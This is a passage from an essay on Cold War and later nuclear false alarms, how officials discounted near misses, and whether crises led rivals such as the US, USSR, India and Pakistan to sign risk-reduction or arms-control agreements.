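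Soviet citizens heard constantly that war was near. One of Andropov's foreign policy aides, Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, later admitted that "we scared our own people". These warnings made real fear harder for outsiders to recognise, because American analysts knew that Moscow had good reasons to exaggerate the danger. Each further warning could strengthen their belief that it was propaganda. The Soviet air force had tried to hide the evidence that Perroots found, which made it more convincing but also meant that few people saw it.

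In the earlier illustration, side A held back only if it was confident enough that B saw the danger and trusted A. Reagan's discovery could make him more confident that Soviet leaders saw the danger, but it gave him little reason to think that they trusted him. It did not change their view of him, because they did not know what he had learned. Any effect therefore depended on Reagan's private belief, and his own advisers were telling him that the Soviet fear was probably an act. Had he lost the 1984 election, his successor would have inherited two intelligence estimates in which analysts concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

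Reagan tried to reduce the danger by talking to Soviet leaders. In June 1984 he wrote that he wanted to meet Chernenko and find out whether the Soviets were afraid, but Chernenko died before they could meet. When Reagan met Gorbachev in Geneva, he could tell him in person what he had wanted to tell the Soviets since November 1983, that the United States did not intend to attack.

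## Near misses that taught rivals little

The war scare of 1983 made Reagan wonder what Soviet leaders feared. A series of false alarms from missile warning systems between 1978 and 1995 did much less to improve relations between Washington and Moscow. These false alarms are the best test of whether a near miss is enough to make rivals act together, because in some cases both governments knew within days what had gone wrong.

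### A false attack and an insulting reply

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though President Jimmy Carter was not aboard. Within minutes, officers concluded that there was no attack.

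Technicians had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that no one could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, apparently learned of the alarm from the press. On 13 November his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a private message for Carter, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance passed on the text in *Memorandum for the President* (1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent". According to the press, no senior American official had heard about the alarm while it lasted. Brezhnev thought this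 made matters worse, because the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without the president knowing.

Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did not believe that Brezhnev was worried. In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President’s Assistant*, he called Brezhnev's message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". He had some grounds for this. The Soviet news agency had taken the same line within two days, and NATO was to decide in December whether to station new American missiles in Europe.

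A false alarm six weeks earlier had not persuaded Odom that Brezhnev might be frightened too. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon telephoned to tell him that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his report to Brzezinski that the false alarm was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

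Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, was more sympathetic. In a memorandum released by the National Security Archive, he wrote that false alerts were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Washington would be concerned if it learned of a similar alert on the Soviet side. He thought the draft reply "kindergarten stuff", and according to Odom he saw no reason to reply at all. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside Odom's account of this view.

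A harsh version went out anyway, after Vance approved it by accident. On 4 December an American diplomat of modest rank gave the Soviet embassy a note that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Moscow replied that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

Washington had meanwhile given its allies a reassuring account. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO told diplomats to stress that human judgment could override malfunctions, and that Moscow was using the incident to weaken support for the new missiles. It did not mention the president's command aircraft, and it wrongly said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

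The alarm of November 1979 therefore counts against the simplest claim, that a near miss is enough. Both governments knew about it and one protested at the highest level, but they reached no agreement. Cohen and others who hold the crisis-first view could fairly object that Carter never believed the missiles were real.

### The 46-cent chip

NORAD raised three more false alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. Its computers regularly sent messages to other headquarters reporting that "000" missiles had been launched. On 3 June, twos replaced some of the zeros, so the messages reported 2 missiles from submarines and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after officers had already found the warning to be false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

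Investigators blamed a 46-cent computer chip. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Brzezinski probably came closer than anyone else in Washington to the kind of fear Cohen describes. Robert Gates, who worked for him and later ran the CIA, recounted the story in his memoirs. Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

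The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date fits Odom's remark, published by the National Security Archive, that the Pentagon's conference call that night had been "eerie". The uncertainty about the date suggests that officials kept poor records of even the most frightening minutes. Brzezinski could not make concessions to Moscow on his own authority, and there is no sign that Carter shared his experience.

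The Soviet government raised the matter again on 16 June 1980, when Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about the alerts. Muskie replied that they created no danger of war because of the "interposition of human judgment". Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he too promised that human safeguards left "no chance" of any irretrievable action.

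This reasoning used only half of the evidence. A false alarm that duty crews catch is a reason to trust the crews, but also a reason to expect more false alarms. Suppose an official expects one serious false alarm every ten years, and thinks it equally likely that the crews catch 99 in 100 or only 90 in 100. The chance that they miss any given alarm is then 5.5%. Four alarms follow in seven months, and the crews catch them all, which lowers the chance of missing the next one to about 4.7%. But if the official now expects even five alarms every ten years, the expected number of missed alarms in a decade more than quadruples, from 0.055 to 0.23.

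### Why organisations prefer the smaller explanation

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied these alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Sagan also found several reasons why organisations often fail to learn from narrow escapes.

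The people who know most about a mistake are usually the people who would take the blame for it, so they report it late, incompletely or not at all. The causes are often ambiguous, which lets senior officers choose the explanation that requires the least change. Blaming a careless operator or a cheap part leaves the design of the system alone. Secrecy then keeps the evidence from outsiders who might have asked harder questions. (AI companies have some of the same reasons to conceal their own incidents.)

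The records on NORAD support him on at least one point. Its officers knew that testing software on the computers that handled live warnings was risky, and they had asked for a separate machine but were turned down for lack of money. In the story of the wrong tape, an individual was blamed for what was partly a budget decision. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the head of the air force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but the next false alarm came less than three months later. The Pentagon approved a separate test system only after the June alarms.

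Sagan's broader conclusion, that officials had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, is harder to reconcile with Brown's memoranda, in which Brown expected the machines to fail again but trusted the people watching them. The military had also learned some lessons since November. NORAD launched no fighters in June, and after the alarm of 3 June the main headquarters kept a telephone conference open to check what they were seeing. A new rule also required NORAD's commander to declare that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions.

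But the United States had repaired only its own procedures. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their screens and put their forces on alert in turn, setting off a chain reaction. One official could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Because this danger involved both countries, neither could deal with it alone.

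### The alarms that stayed in Moscow

The Soviet Union had suffered nearly the same accident 22 months before Brezhnev protested. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a demonstration that the commander of a radar unit in the Far East gave for a visiting party official on 13 January 1978. He ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Another headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

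It is unclear whether Brezhnev knew of this in November 1979. If he did, an admission would have been embarrassing, but much harder for Odom to dismiss as propaganda. Carter could have answered that both countries had fed practice attacks into live systems and should compare what they had done about it. Instead, Shulman had to ask his colleagues to imagine a Soviet false alert, although two had occurred in the previous two years.

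| Date | Whose system | What it reported | Apparent cause | Did the rival hear of it within days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Soviet | Missiles from China | Training data in a live computer | No sign of it |
| March 1979 | Soviet | An American missile | A trajectory meant for calibration | No sign of it |
| November 1979 | American | About 1,400 Soviet missiles | Test software | Yes |
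| June 1980 | American | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines | Probably a faulty chip | Yes |
| September 1983 | Soviet | Several American missiles | Software misread unusual light | No |
| January 1995 | Russian | A rocket from Norway | A notice that did not reach the radar crew | Yes |

Before 1991, American false alarms leaked to newspapers but Soviet ones did not, so only Moscow had the chance to be frightened by its rival's mistakes. Americans had not heard of any comparable Soviet accidents, which may help to explain why they found Soviet protests hypocritical or staged.

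The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer. Satellites that had entered service nine months earlier appeared to detect several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he could not see any launch on the visual display, knew that the system was new and unreliable, and reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with so few missiles.

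The Soviet leadership took the false alarm seriously. A commission reported to the defence minister that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. But nobody told the Americans. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates the story's popularity in the Western media from 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Like the danger aboard the submarine B-59, the false alarm could not have added to a shared fear at the time.

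Podvig thinks the alarm was extremely unlikely to lead to catastrophe, although Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help. Soviet procedure also did not provide for launching missiles on a warning alone. At most, the leadership could have sent a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

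### A Norwegian rocket and a centre that never opened

By January 1995 the Cold War was over, Russia had a free press and its government was on fairly good terms with Washington. If secrecy and hostility were the only obstacles to learning from a near miss, learning should have been much easier by then. On 25 January Norway launched a rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was larger than any rocket fired from that site before, and a Russian warning radar picked it up. Norway had given notice, but it seems not to have reached the radar's operators.

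The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the portable terminal that linked him to his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No independent source has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated Yeltsin's to him a day later. A news agency had also reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, then withdrawn the story. So the event was widely known, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had been a near miss or only a mislaid letter that Yeltsin later boasted about.

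Norway changed its notification procedures, but a joint response by Russia and the United States took longer. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share warnings of missile launches. In June 2000 Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to set up a centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would monitor launches together. The two governments then argued about taxes and legal liability, relations worsened, and the centre never opened.

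For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers had nevertheless sat together at an air force base in Colorado and watched the same warning data, because both governments feared that computers would misread the date. Specialists had predicted this danger, though nobody had lived through it. The governments couldn't postpone the deadline, as they could with the permanent centre.

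### How people judge a lucky escape

Officials have reasons to play down a near miss in public, but psychologists have found that people also discount near misses when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that people count a failure averted partly by chance as a success, and so feel safer afterwards even when the calculated risk has not changed.

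In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants operated a Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it. Everyone received data on how often such a vehicle might fail, but only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. A 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen gave figures from a version of this task in which a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three quarters of the people who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

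Some of that gap may be reasonable. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, it would survive three in a row only about 22% of the time, so someone who heard that it had survived might sensibly suspect that 40% was too high. But a difference of roughly sixty percentage points is very large for a few lines about the past to produce. The same article describes another experiment where this defence does not apply. Business students, NASA staff and contractors judged a manager who had skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. They rated the manager about as highly when the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right place as when nothing went wrong.

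Near misses do not always reassure people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A family whose house has stood through three hurricanes may stay at home for the fourth, but they are more likely to leave if a tree fell beside the children's bedroom during the third. The researchers found the same pattern in decisions about hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience with the hazard.

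In 1979, Washington and Moscow argued over how to interpret a false alarm. Brezhnev saw it as a near disaster, while the State Department told NATO that the safeguards had prevented one. Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete, which is partly why neither government could persuade the other.

Kalanyos's *What Luck Has to Do With It* takes a more hopeful view of the events of 1983 and finds that experiences of nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. Reagan's curiosity about Soviet fears gives this some support. Petrov's alarm stayed secret from Washington, so it provides very little evidence that such experiences lead rivals to act together.

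### From individuals to governments

These results apply only partly to governments, but officials seem to be overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries, all NATO members or partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, much like the general public, although two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

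But that study measured how well people judge uncertainty, not how they respond to a narrow escape. The officials were also especially prone to believing things that were false, and in a tense week that bias might produce unnecessary alarm rather than complacency.

Governments can also correct an individual's mistake, or make it worse. In 1980 Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts and published a report, and the government's own auditors wrote another. Participants in experiments have no such oversight. But they also lose nothing by admitting that an escape was lucky, while a government planning to station missiles in Europe could. The experiments also involve no rival, so they help to explain why Muskie and Brown felt reassured, but Odom's belief that he was seeing a propaganda campaign is better explained by the political setting.

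### Luck that looks like control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas applies a similar argument to the whole nuclear age. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of a European Union research project he coordinated, asks whether strategy or luck has prevented nuclear disaster. Pelopidas argues that in some cases, including the Cuban missile crisis, the outcome depended on things no government controlled. States that came through such cases tend to credit their own management, and each further year without a war seems to confirm this view, much as three peaceful outcomes reassured the minister in the earlier invented example. If their control had failed completely even once, there might be no officials left to correct it.

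The argument does not show how much of any particular escape was due to luck. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that the escapes were partly due to design. Around 1970 the leadership had decided to rely on missiles that could survive an attack, so it did not have to act on a warning within minutes. Officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, so they thought an attack without one was unlikely. They also distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and the crews at all but one recognised the error and ignored the order.

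But these protections depended on circumstances. An officer who dismisses a warning because the world is calm would not have that reason during a confrontation like the one over Cuba. Better equipment might remove the distrust that made crews careful. Podvig adds that secrecy inside the nuclear forces makes it impossible to know whether they learned from their accidents.

Russia's rules for nuclear launch may also have changed. In 2020 it published a doctrine that allows it to use nuclear weapons when it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen the wording to keep opponents guessing, and may still follow the old procedure. If Russia has moved to launching on warning, false alarms have become more dangerous, and the officers who handle the next one will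 have less time than the Soviet system gave Petrov's superiors.

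## How often agreements followed crises

Rivals can agree on a shared danger without a crisis. In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to ban nuclear explosions and military bases in Antarctica, though nobody had come close to fighting there. The false alarms show that a near miss is not enough to produce an agreement. A crisis might still make agreement more likely or affect what kind of agreement rivals reach, but testing those weaker claims requires counting cases.

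### Fifteen agreements

The table lists fifteen agreements on nuclear or military dangers that included at least one pair of rivals. An agreement counts as following a shock if, in the 24 months before it, the parties went through a crisis with each other or both learned of a serious accident of the kind it addresses. Each gap starts in the month the crisis peaked or the accident happened. Two agreements have a separate label because they restrict only how states may use weapons or what they may attack.

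| Date | Agreement | Preceding shock | Gap in months | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | None | – | Limits weapons |
| June 1963 | US–Soviet hotline | Cuba | 8 | Reduces risk |
| Aug 1963 | Partial test ban | Cuba | 10 | Limits weapons |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | – | Limits weapons |
| Sept 1971 | US–Soviet accident measures | None | – | Reduces risk |
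| May 1972 | ABM Treaty and SALT I | None | – | Limits weapons |
| Sept 1986 | Early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl | 5 | Reduces risk |
| Sept 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1983 war scare | 46 | Reduces risk |
| Dec 1987 | INF Treaty | 1983 war scare | 49 | Limits weapons |
| Dec 1988 | India–Pakistan ban on attacking nuclear sites | Brasstacks | 23 | Limits use only |
| Apr 1991 | India–Pakistan notice of exercises | Kashmir crisis of 1990 | 11 | Reduces risk |
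| Feb 1999 | India–Pakistan Lahore memorandum | None | – | Reduces risk |
| Oct 2005 | India–Pakistan notice of missile tests | Standoff of 2001–02 | 41 | Reduces risk |
| Feb 2008 | US–China defence telephone link | Collision of 2001 | 82 | Reduces risk |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons and AI | None | – | Limits use only |

By this rule, a third of the agreements followed a shock.

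| | Limits weapons | Limits use only | Reduces risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| No recent shock | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

One of the five agreements that followed a shock limited weapons, compared with four of the other ten. This weakly supports the idea that shocks mostly produce measures that require little of either side. If shocks had no bearing on the type of agreement, there would still be about a 43% chance that at most one of the five weapons limits followed a shock.

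The pattern could reverse if two debatable events were counted as shocks. Khrushchev's first Berlin ultimatum came 13 months before the Antarctic Treaty, and Kosygin's threat over the hotline in June 1967 came 13 months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither is counted here, because it is doubtful that leaders on both sides thought war was close. If both were counted, three of the seven agreements that followed a shock would limit weapons, compared with two of the other eight.

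The sample is also selective. It leaves out SALT II (1979) and START I (1991), which limited long-range weapons in years without a crisis, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, which came nine months after American forces went on worldwide alert during the Arab-Israeli war. A list of agreements can show that a crisis is unnecessary, but finding out how often crises lead to agreement requires starting with a list of crises.

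The rivals have had at least two years to act on eleven shocks: the Cuban crisis, the Chinese–Soviet clashes of 1969, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the 1983 war scare, Chernobyl, Brasstacks, the Kashmir crisis of 1990, the Norwegian rocket, the Kargil war of 1999, the collision of 2001 and the standoff of 2001 and 2002. Four led to a new agreement within two years. These were three of the six crises in the strict sense and one of the other five shocks. Crises therefore led to agreements more often than near misses and accidents did, as Cohen would expect. But people remember shocks partly because something came of them, so the true share of shocks that lead to agreements is probably lower.

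### Agreements in quiet years

Fear about territory played some part in the Antarctic Treaty. Shapley's *Antarctic Treaty* traces the diplomacy to the Australian minister R. G. Casey, who in 1955 called Soviet plans for regular flights to the continent "most menacing". Casey worried that Soviet scientists coming for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme, would stay and claim land. Scientists from twelve nations worked in Antarctica during the programme, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, and twelve governments signed the treaty.

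The final negotiations took seven weeks. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* explains that Antarctica had no military bases to remove, and that neither Washington nor Moscow claimed any part of it. Any signatory could send an observer anywhere on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union accepted inspection there because it had nothing to hide, but would refuse it at home in the test-ban talks.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with something much more valuable, nuclear weapons, but it required little of the two governments that drafted it, because they already had the bomb and wanted to keep it from others. Moscow worried most about West Germany, and the talks progressed after Washington let a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet lapse. The countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections, while the United States and the Soviet Union promised only to negotiate in good faith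 about their own arsenals.

The accident measures agreement of 1971 is the clearest case of rivals treating accidental war as a common problem without a new scare. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), early sessions of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) showed that both sides were concerned about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. Under the agreement, each side must immediately tell the other about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or any unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, if either could create a risk of war.

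This duty to report was eight years old in November 1979, when NORAD's screens falsely showed a large missile attack, yet Brezhnev apparently learned of the alarm from the press. American officials could argue that the duty did not apply, because there had been no object to report and no risk of war. The two governments had foreseen roughly the right danger in 1971, but had left each other to judge when an error was serious enough to report.

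Eight months after the accident measures, the same talks produced the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement, known as SALT I, that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) begins by stating that nuclear war would have "devastating consequences for all mankind", so both governments professed a shared fear although there had been no recent crisis. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The Soviet missile build-up had also ended American superiority, which made a freeze easier for Moscow to accept. Sceptics trace part of that build-up to the Soviet humiliation over Cuba, so the crisis may have helped bring about limits ten years later by first making the arms race worse.

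A supporter of the crisis-first view could answer that Brezhnev and Kosygin, both senior figures in 1962, may still have remembered Cuba. But if a fright can produce an agreement 115 months later, then almost every Cold War arms control treaty followed one, and no evidence could count against the view.

In the most recent case, and the first to involve AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so before any AI system had come close to launching a missile. But they gave up very little, because American policy already required human control and neither government was known to want anything else. The statement also included no way to check compliance. It shows that the United States and China can publicly acknowledge a shared worry about AI before an accident, which Eisenhower and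 Khrushchev did not manage to do about accidental war, but not that they would accept a limit on something they wanted to do.

### Collisions at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 fits neither row of the count, because it followed a long series of small shocks. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks over the other side's ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* reports that the historian David Winkler attributes these incidents partly to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban crisis. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

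No single collision would have frightened a president, but naval officers on both sides dealt with the problem regularly and knew that the other navy did too. They had also seen enough incidents to know which manoeuvres caused trouble, and nobody can learn that from one spectacular event. So they wrote practical rules. Ships following the other fleet must keep a safe distance, and aircraft may not simulate attacks. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either navy.

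The two navies also agreed to meet every year, and they kept meeting after détente ended. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the 1980 meeting went ahead despite a dispute. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around one American vessel, the *Harlan County*, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the Americans went, though they declined the lavish outings. In 1983, the year of the war scare, the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped".

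### India and Pakistan after each crisis

India and Pakistan have had more crises than any other pair of nuclear rivals, and several were followed by agreements. Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87, led Pakistan to move its own forces towards the border. The Week's *How massive Army exercise led to India-Pak nuclear non-aggression treaty* (2020) reports that the December 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations is widely considered a spin-off of the negotiations that followed Brasstacks.

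The Brasstacks crisis may have helped turn India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities into a written agreement, but the idea predated it. Their leaders had made the promise verbally in December 1985, a year before Brasstacks. Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister when the agreement was signed in December 1988, had come to power only that month. Under the agreement, the two countries have exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear facilities every January for more than three decades, even when official channels were closed, according to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024).

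The April 1991 agreement on advance notice of military exercises was a more direct response to Brasstacks, though it came four years later and eleven months after another crisis, over Kashmir. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1993 that the Kashmir crisis had come close to nuclear war, but researchers at the Stimson Center (1998) questioned whether either side had seriously considered one.

In the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, India and Pakistan promised further nuclear safeguards. It came nine months after both had tested nuclear weapons, but it did not follow a confrontation. Within three months, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir, near Kargil, and the two countries were fighting. Dawn's *Indo-Pak CBMs* reports that the fighting disrupted the Lahore process, which resumed only in 2004. That year the two sides agreed on a nuclear hotline, 25 months after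 the peak of their next standoff, which is one month too late to count here. They agreed to give notice of missile tests in 2005 and to report nuclear accidents in 2007.

Two of these four crises were followed by an agreement within 24 months, about the same rate as for months picked at random. Of the 240 months from January 1987 to December 2006, 126 (just over half) were followed within 24 months by one of the agreements of 1988, 1991, 1999, 2004, 2005 and 2007.

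None of these measures limited the arsenals, and each country has since built well over a hundred warheads. Some of the measures have also weakened. Miller notes that observers describe the hotline between the foreign ministries as moribund. The older line between the two armies gets more use and helped end a war in May 2025.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed the two countries' shared rivers since 1960. On 7 May India attacked targets in Pakistan in what it called Operation Sindoor. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and air attacks for four days, until their armies' operations chiefs arranged a ceasefire by telephone.

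Little has come of it since. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026) reports that serving officials joined informal talks in Sri Lanka thirteen months later on communicating in a crisis. *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a reopened back channel, but also stalled trade and a still-suspended water treaty. By August, India's emphasis on deterrence had narrowed the scope for talks, according to Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026). Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that relations were perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947. The crisis may still produce an agreement before the 24 months end in May 2027, but the first sixteen months fit the sceptical view best.

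### A collision and a reactor

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

Before the Hainan collision, the United States and China already had the kind of arrangements that such accidents usually inspire. FAS lists an agreement of January 1998 to consult on safety at sea, and Miller dates a hotline between the two governments to April of that year. Neither prevented the collision, and American diplomats complained that their Chinese counterparts did not answer the telephone for hours. After the collision, the two countries took almost seven years to agree on a line between their defence ministries, and more than thirteen to agree on rules for encounters at sea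 and in the air. Neither government had been afraid of war, and the aftermath looks much like the earlier illustration, in which a shock that B blamed on A left the two further from restraint than before.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 led to a much faster response. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the accident, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring states to report any accident likely to spread dangerous radiation across borders.

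Blame helps explain the speed here too, because only one government was at fault and it wanted to repair its reputation. Gorbachev had called for an early-warning system in May. The drafters also had a text to start from, since the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Those guidelines had had little effect before Chernobyl, which suggests that the accident made governments willing to adopt what specialists had already written.

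But the convention only required states to share information, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. A treaty requiring governments to run their reactors safely came only in 1994.

### Two meetings in Geneva

If most agreements come without a shock, expert assessments might help bring some of them about. Two meetings in Geneva in 1958 suggest when they can. The meeting on detecting nuclear tests, held in July and August, gave diplomats a basis for negotiation. The one on surprise attack, which opened in November, ended with nothing agreed, even though East and West took part in both and surprise attack was at least as grave a danger as secret tests.

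The first meeting almost failed as well. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that Soviet delegates spent two days demanding a promise to stop testing if the meeting succeeded. The Western side refused, and after a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow, the Soviet delegates accepted a purely technical agenda. Delegates could then be persuaded by evidence. When the two sides disagreed about how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests, and the Soviet side accepted their much shorter ranges.

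Politics still mattered, but the experts reached compromises. Moscow feared that flights to collect radioactive dust would be used for spying, so the experts agreed that each country would fly its own planes with foreign observers aboard. To detect explosions as small as one kiloton, the West first wanted about 650 monitoring posts and the Soviet side wanted 100. After the experts raised the threshold to five kilotons, the West asked for only 160 to 170 posts and the Soviet side went up to 130. Moscow finally accepted the Western number.

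The surprise attack meeting never settled on an agenda. *Conference at Geneva* (The Press, 1958) reports that the ten delegations had been deadlocked over it since the first day. The West wanted to discuss inspection, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss limits on weapons as well. Soviet delegates declared "unalterable opposition" even to discussing monitoring alone, according to a memorandum by American scientists. President Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian, passed the memorandum to the State Department in *Letter From Killian to Herter*. Vassily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, accused the West of using the talks to prepare a surprise attack.

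The American scientists themselves saw a related problem. Inspectors who could spot preparations for an attack would also learn where the other side's forces were. As missiles replaced bombers, this knowledge would help an attacker more while giving the defender less warning. A seismograph can detect an explosion without revealing a missile base, but no instrument could warn of a surprise attack without revealing such information. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, George Kistiakowsky, who soon succeeded Killian, thought inspection alone would not be enough because nobody could monitor missile-carrying submarines.

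An assessment seems to help when governments have already agreed on a narrow question, when the answer will not endanger either side, and when both would like to use it. Even then, new data may undermine it. The experts of 1958 had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. New American tests that autumn persuaded the Pentagon that the proposed network would reach the promised reliability only for explosions of 20 kilotons, rather than five. American officials still felt unable to abandon the report. One argued, in a discussion published by the Office of the Historian, that doing so would put the United States "in a very bad posture".

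When the scientists met again in late 1959, they divided by nationality, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows. Both sides related the seismic magnitude of an explosion, M, to its force in kilotons, Y:

- The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y.
- The Soviet formula was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a 20-kiloton bomb, the two formulas give almost the same magnitude, about 4.95 and 5.07. For a one-kiloton bomb, where log Y is zero, they give 3.65 and 4.2. This difference matters because weak tremors are far more common than strong ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish such a test from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American estimate, and from 3,000 by the final Soviet estimate. Barth found no sign that either group was lying. The limited data supported both readings, and each group trusted the one that suited its government.

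### A war on paper

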